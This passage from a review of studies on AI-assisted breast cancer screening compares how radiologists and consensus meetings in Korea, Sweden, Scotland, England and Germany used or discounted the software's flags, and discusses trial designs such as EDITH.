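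It is unclear why these specialists improved when the DeepHealth specialists did not. The two results may not conflict, because on a rough calculation the DeepHealth specialists' results are compatible with anything from a 6% fall in detection to a 21% rise. The products, the women screened and the way each practice worked also differed.

### A locked first reading in Korea

Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, studied 24,543 women at six Korean university hospitals that took part in the national screening programme. A single breast radiologist with more than ten years' experience read each examination without software and recorded a decision. The workstation then locked that decision before displaying Lunit's score and marks, the order that many supporters of withholding recommend. The radiologist recorded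 a second decision and used both readings to decide whether to recall the woman.

Five general radiologists later read the same examinations in the same order as a simulation, with no effect on the women's care.

| Reader | Cancers found | Women recalled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists, first decision | 123 | 1,100 (4.5%) | 977 |
| Breast radiologists, after seeing the output | 140 | 1,113 (4.5%) | 973 |
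| General radiologists, first decision | 95 | 1,548 (6.3%) | 1,453 |
| General radiologists, after seeing the output | 120 | 1,690 (6.9%) | 1,570 |
| Software alone | 128 | 1,535 (6.3%) | 1,407 |

The breast radiologists found 17 more cancers after they saw the software's output, with almost no change in recalls. This shows that readers can benefit from the software even if they have to judge the images first. Nobody read with the score visible from the start, so the results don't show whether the radiologists would have done better or worse that way.

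Some of the gain may have come simply from reading the examinations twice. Every second reading used the software, so there was no second reading without it for comparison. The radiologists also knew during the first reading that they would have the software's help later, which may have made them less thorough.

The recall rate stayed steady even though the breast radiologists changed many of their decisions. When the same reader judges each case twice, the width of the confidence interval depends on how many decisions changed in either direction. The interval that Chang and colleagues report implies that the radiologists changed about 500 decisions, adding roughly 260 recalls and withdrawing roughly 250. Locking in their first decision therefore did not make them stick to it.

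By the same method, none of the 250 withdrawn recalls appears to have involved a confirmed cancer. But the study could easily have missed one, because a woman whose radiologist withdrew the recall usually had no further tests, and any cancer would come to light only if someone diagnosed it later. Chang and colleagues plan to check the national cancer registry for cancers diagnosed within two years of screening, with results due after 2026.

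The simulation is more informative here, because the general radiologists' decisions did not determine who had further tests. By the same calculation, after seeing the output they identified about 28 cancers they had first missed and dropped about 3 they had first identified correctly, so the display helped far more often than it misled them. Their 142 extra recalls included 25 extra cancers, or about one in six.

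A Korean government-backed medical device fund paid for the study. The researchers declared no competing interests, though they thanked Lunit for its support.

The general radiologists would have done at least as well by following the software. After seeing its output, they found 120 cancers and recalled 1,690 women, while the software alone would have found 128 and recalled 1,535. The difference in cancers could be chance, but the difference in recalls was statistically significant. The breast radiologists added their own judgment to the software's, finding more cancers than it did and raising about 430 fewer false alarms. Both groups had earlier mammograms for comparison, which the software did not use, so access to them alone does not explain why only the breast radiologists did better than the software.

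## Programmes in which the software read separately or spoke only at the extremes

In the Korean study, the same radiologist judged the images and then decided how far to trust the software. At a Stockholm hospital, readers judged the images without the software's output, and a consensus meeting then settled any disagreement between them and the software. Twelve German screening sites showed readers a result only when the software rated an examination clearly normal or highly suspicious.

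### Three separate readings in Stockholm

The Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists read each examination without knowing each other's decision or the software's (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Lunit's software was the third reader, with a flagging threshold of 53.4. An examination went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists if any of the three readers flagged it.

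Because all three read every examination, the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting, and what came of it:

| Readers | Sent to the meeting | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 |
| One radiologist and the software | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 |
| Software alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 |
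| Two radiologists and the software | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the software increased the number of cancers found by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and reduced recalls by 4%. The two radiologists plus the software found 19 more cancers than the radiologists alone, but also made 87 more recalls.

Replacing a radiologist also saves far more reading time than it adds in meetings. For every 100,000 women, it removes 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 cases to the meeting. At the Norwegian speeds of 25 seconds per reading and two minutes per case, this saves about 690 hours of reading and adds 52 hours of meetings.

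The four rows are less independent than they look, because the people at the same meeting decided every case and knew what the other readers had thought. A hospital that relied on the software alone would have no radiologists' readings to bring to the meeting, and might recall different women. The design also can't show which combination leaves fewer interval cancers, since every woman had all three readings. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and one researcher had received speaker fees from the company.

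### Whom the meeting believed

The radiologists at the meeting could see all of the software's output: the examination score, an outline around each suspicious region and a score for each region. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) analysed how the radiologists used this information for 54,991 of the women. The last column of the table gives the number of cancers found divided by the number of examinations flagged.

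| Flagged by | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) | 28.3 |

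The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the software. But the women it recalled on the software's flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those it recalled on one radiologist's flag. A gap remains when only invasive cancers are counted. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled on the software's flag alone had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag.

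This is evidence of under-reliance, since the meeting seems to have given the software's flags less weight than they deserved. The cases with two flags are stronger evidence, because at least one radiologist had also flagged the examination. The meeting recalled fewer women when the second flag came from the software than when it came from another radiologist, although it found seven times as many cancers per examination flagged by the software and a radiologist. The two groups could have had equal cancer rates only if the meeting had missed 52 cancers among the 269 women it dismissed after both radiologists had flagged them, which is hardly believable.

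The meeting also relied heavily on radiologists' judgement when the software had not flagged a woman. It recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, nearly half of all recalls, and 18 of them (2.9%) had cancer. On average, these recalls were only just worthwhile by the illustrative 2% rule.

### Why lower recall may be partly justified

A high cancer rate among recalled women doesn't prove that the meeting should have recalled more women. Suppose 1,800 of the software's flags were on obvious scars and unchanged benign spots, and the other 86 were on lesions that looked suspicious once someone pointed them out. The meeting would then be right to recall only the 86, and a fifth of them might well have cancer. Judging whether it recalled too few requires knowing how many of the 1,800 dismissed women had cancer. If more than 36 did, the meeting should have recalled them all under the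 2% rule. Even if fewer did, some of them may have been women it should have recalled.

Two negative readings are also evidence. Across the study, 7.8% of the examinations flagged by the software led to a cancer diagnosis. A decision not to recall after Norwegian double reading had a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, which would lower that 7.8% to about 1.8%. The calculation is rough because the software and the readers look at the same images, but it puts the average woman flagged by the software alone close to the threshold for recall. Those at the meeting had good reason to dismiss many of these flags, but had difficulty knowing which ones to dismiss.

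Dembrower and colleagues accept part of this, suggesting in the 2023 report that knowing two colleagues had found nothing "nudged" those at the meeting towards a negative decision. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes their later caveat that the signs flagged by the software may be less obvious to a radiologist. The accompanying editorial, Grimm (2025), *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, has a firmer title than the data support, though according to AuntMinnie it also says that longer follow-up is needed to count the missed cancers. The researchers plan to look for interval cancers among the women dismissed at the meeting.

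In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) evaluated the software Mia in 10,889 women and recorded why reviewers dismissed its flags (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Readers finished their usual double reading, including any arbitration (the British term for settling disagreements between readers), before anyone saw Mia's results. If Mia recommended recall and the readers had decided against it, reviewers checked the examination once more with Mia's marks visible.

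The reviewers recalled 55 of 1,345 such women (4.1%), and 11 of the 55 had cancer, almost the same proportions as in Stockholm. In 53.6% of the dismissals, the reason was that there had been no notable change since earlier mammograms. In another 37%, the marked region looked benign or was a calcified blood vessel. These are sound reasons, and they suggest that the reviewers judged the marks rather than rejecting them on principle.

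Almost two thirds of the reviews, however, took 30 seconds or less, and these led to only seven recalls, three of which found cancer. Four of the 11 extra cancers were in cases that had already been through arbitration without the software, so the marks apparently led reviewers to reverse an earlier joint decision.

### Dismissed flags with known outcomes

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second of the two original readers with software made by Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. Because the mammograms had 39 months of follow-up, the researchers could count the cancers that arbitration dismissed.

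The table shows the results when the two readings came from one person and the software:

| | Flagged by either reader | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers originally found at screening | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| 136 interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| 44,879 women without cancer | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the software together flagged about a third of the cancers that the original screening had missed or that came to light three years later. Arbitration then discarded about three quarters of those flags. The final sensitivity, 49.2%, was hardly better than the 48.0% for two human readers. (Both figures are low because they count cancers found up to three years later.)

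Whether the arbitrators dismissed too many women depends on which cancers should count. They dismissed about 3,860 healthy women and 117 women with cancer, so 2.9% of those dismissed had cancer, which is above the 2% threshold. But 61 of the 117 cancers were found only at the next screening round, and further tests might have found nothing three years earlier. Without those 61, the share falls to 1.4%, which suggests the arbitrators did not dismiss too many.

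The software had flagged 93 of the 117. Experts had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of these. In 36 of the 84, the software had marked somewhere else, so an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious at the mark was correct about that spot. In 24 women, the software had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still decided against recall. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other places, and in four women with more than one cancer, it had marked only one of them. So roughly half of these dismissals involved a mark on a real cancer.

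Separate reading can also overload the people who settle disagreements. With the software, arbitrations more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and rose by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), estimated a 60% rise in arbitration readings, although total reading time fell by about a third.

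### A German meeting that recalled more

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women in one German screening unit. As in Stockholm, two radiologists read each examination without the software's results, and participants in the consensus meeting could see them. Every examination that scored 10 or that either radiologist found suspicious went to the meeting.

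The software added 861 cases to the 1,403 that the radiologists had referred. The meeting recalled 149 more women, 10 of whom had cancer, so detection rose by 9.5%, from 105 cancers to 115. The German meeting recalled 17% of the women flagged by the software alone, about four times the share in Stockholm or Aberdeen:

| Flagged by the software alone | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
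|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

The German meeting recalled four times as many women as the Swedish and Scottish reviewers but found only slightly more cancers per flagged examination. This suggests that the stricter reviewers caught most of the cancers that further tests could have confirmed. The comparison is loose, because the programmes used different software and thresholds and screened women of different ages, and each figure rests on 19 cancers or fewer. Still, it is evidence against explaining the Stockholm figures by distrust alone. The German recalls were also worthwhile by the 2% rule, since 6.7% of the recalled women had cancer.

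The German results also show why it matters that the radiologists read without the score. The software gave 13 of the 115 cancers a score below 10, or scored the examination 10 only because of a finding in the other breast. Radiologists found all 13 without a low score to reassure them. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors the main drug treatments target. All nine invasive cancers that only the software flagged were a slower-growing, hormone-sensitive type. Some of those nine might have done little harm before the next screening round, so the 9.5% figure probably overstates the value of the extra detection.

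The software flagged 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while the average reader found seven. The study had no follow-up for interval cancers, so its figures exclude cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

### Alerts and "normal" labels in PRAIM

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, used a different design, in which 119 radiologists could choose, for each examination, between their usual workstation and a viewer made by the German company Vara. The study covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the study's authors work for Vara.

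The viewer showed the software's result in two situations:

- If the software found an examination highly unsuspicious, the worklist labelled it "normal" before the radiologist opened it. This applied to 57% of all examinations.
- If the software found an examination highly suspicious, the radiologist first read it without help. An alert appeared only if the radiologist judged it unsuspicious. It showed the suspicious region and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

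The radiologist read all examinations between these extremes without any AI output. The alert can't cause a reader to abandon a correct suspicion, because it appears only after the reader has dismissed an examination, but the "normal" label can, because the reader sees it before deciding.

Radiologists who used the viewer found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted and depend heavily on the adjustment.

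### What the adjustment does

Radiologists used the viewer more often for examinations that the software had labelled normal. These made up 59.4% of the examinations read with the viewer and 53.3% of those read without it. The viewer group therefore had a higher proportion of low-risk examinations, which would by itself lower its detection rate. Some pairs of radiologists also used the viewer more than others, and pairs differ in how many women they recall.

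To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the probability that each examination would be in the viewer group, given the pair of radiologists and the software's result. They then weighted each examination by its probability of being in the other group. If examinations of a certain kind had an 80% chance of being read with the viewer, those read with it were weighted 0.2 and those read without it 0.8. This gives the two groups the same mix of readers and software results, and gives the most weight to the kinds of examination split most evenly between the groups.

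| Per 1,000 women | With the viewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a small fall. The adjusted figures may well be right, but they depend heavily on the statistical model. It can't correct for unrecorded influences on the choice of viewer, such as a radiologist switching to the usual workstation because something on the image looked odd.

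Eisemann and colleagues tested for such leftover bias with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment works. They found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher. A bias of 10%, enough to account for more than half of the reported gain, would therefore have been hard to detect. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening round to the model left the result unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring.

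More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a change that was not statistically significant.

### How readers answered the alerts

The alert counts don't depend on the comparison between groups. Of the 260,739 examinations read with the viewer, 3,959 (1.5%) were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The alert appeared for 2,233 of these, and the radiologists accepted it for 1,077 (48%). Half of the accepted alerts (541) led to recall, and 204 women had cancer.

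Of the alerts, 9% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% of the software's lone flags in Stockholm. The alerts were also much rarer, and radiologists had more reason to take them seriously, but they still rejected 1,156. Accepting an alert only sends the case to a consensus meeting, which takes minutes and is a much smaller step than a recall, so a reader should accept one on very little suspicion. If more than 23 of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, even recalling all of them would have been better than rejecting the alerts, by the 2% rule.

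The 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, but the alerts added fewer than that, because each woman had two readers and the second would have found some of these cancers without an alert. If the second reader would have found half, the alerts added about 0.4 per 1,000 of the adjusted gain of 1.0. The rest of the gain would need another explanation, such as more careful reading of examinations without a "normal" label, or bias that the adjustment missed.

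The "normal" labels may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the rate found without the viewer, the viewer group would have had about 36, or 16 more than were found. False reassurance would produce this pattern, and readers did spend less time on these examinations (a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those with no label). But the same pattern would appear if radiologists moved odd-looking cases to the usual workstation, and the difference is close to what chance could produce. Even if the labels caused the whole shortfall, the alerts probably helped radiologists find more cancers than the labels led them to miss.

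Readers using the viewer sent 8,032 examinations labelled normal to the consensus meeting, which recalled 1,905 of the women. Of those recalled, 20 (about 1%) had cancer, so the average recall in this group was not worthwhile by the 2% rule. As in the Swedish MASAI trial, readers gave a low rating less weight than the calculation supports.

### The British trial

In November 2026, NHS England said in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that the health service had begun inviting women to EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial the government had announced in February 2025. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years at 30 sites, beginning in Cambridge.

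ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, explains that researchers will assign whole clinic days at random to one of three procedures. Each site uses one software product and runs all three:

| | Who reads | What readers know about the software's result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Two people | No software |
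| Software as second reader | One person, then the software | The software's result comes after the person has read |
| Software used for sorting | One person if the software rates the likelihood of cancer low, two if high | Readers know the rating when they read |

In the sorting group, examinations with a very high score go to arbitration whatever the readers think, so no single reader can dismiss the software's strongest warnings, though the arbitrators still can. The registry entry doesn't specify whether arbitrators will see marks and region scores, which the Stockholm results suggest matters. Each site will also have a short introductory phase. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), two people will read as usual in that phase but may take the software's result into account, partly to get used to it.

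The main outcomes are cancers found and women recalled. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also record how often cases go to arbitration and how readers behave with different products and thresholds. Counting interval cancers will take another three years.

### The comparison nobody has randomised

Separate reading keeps the software from influencing the readers' first judgment, as its supporters want. But when the software flags an examination that the readers thought normal, someone must still decide what to do, and that person sees the score and the marks and knows that colleagues disagreed with the software. Separate reading also changes the typical error. Readers who see a low score may follow it too readily, while those at the Stockholm meeting seem to have given high scores too little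 weight. Under-reliance is the safer error because it only loses the software's help.

None of these studies shows whether a programme finds more cancers by displaying the score from the start or by holding it back. EDITH comes closest because it assigns both approaches at random, but it will compare each software group with usual practice, not with the other. The two groups also differ in more than the display. In one, the software replaces a reader, and in the other, it sorts examinations to set how many people read each one. If the sorting group finds more cancers, the reason could be the second reader for high-risk examinations.

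The missing trial would vary only when readers see the score and marks, keeping the software, the threshold, the number of readers for each examination and the arbitration rules the same. On randomly chosen clinic days, readers would see the score and marks as soon as they opened an examination, and on other days only after they had entered a decision. On those other days, the worklist would also have to hide the software's sorting.

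Such a trial would need to be very large. With 220,000 women in each group, the size of an EDITH group, and a usual detection rate of 8 per 1,000, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 cancers per 1,000. Two ways of displaying the same software's output may well differ by less than that. Comparing interval cancers would require even more women.

The consensus meeting is easier to study, because researchers can concentrate on the cases where readers and software disagree. A smaller British study registered with ISRCTN has a target of about 6,876 examinations, and arbitrators see the software's output in one of its two randomly assigned groups. At British detection rates it will contain about 60 cancers, too few to compare detection between the groups. Researchers could test distrust more directly in a reader experiment by showing arbitrators the same marked lesion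 and telling a random half that a colleague had marked it and the rest that the software had. Any difference in recall would then be due to the stated source of the mark.
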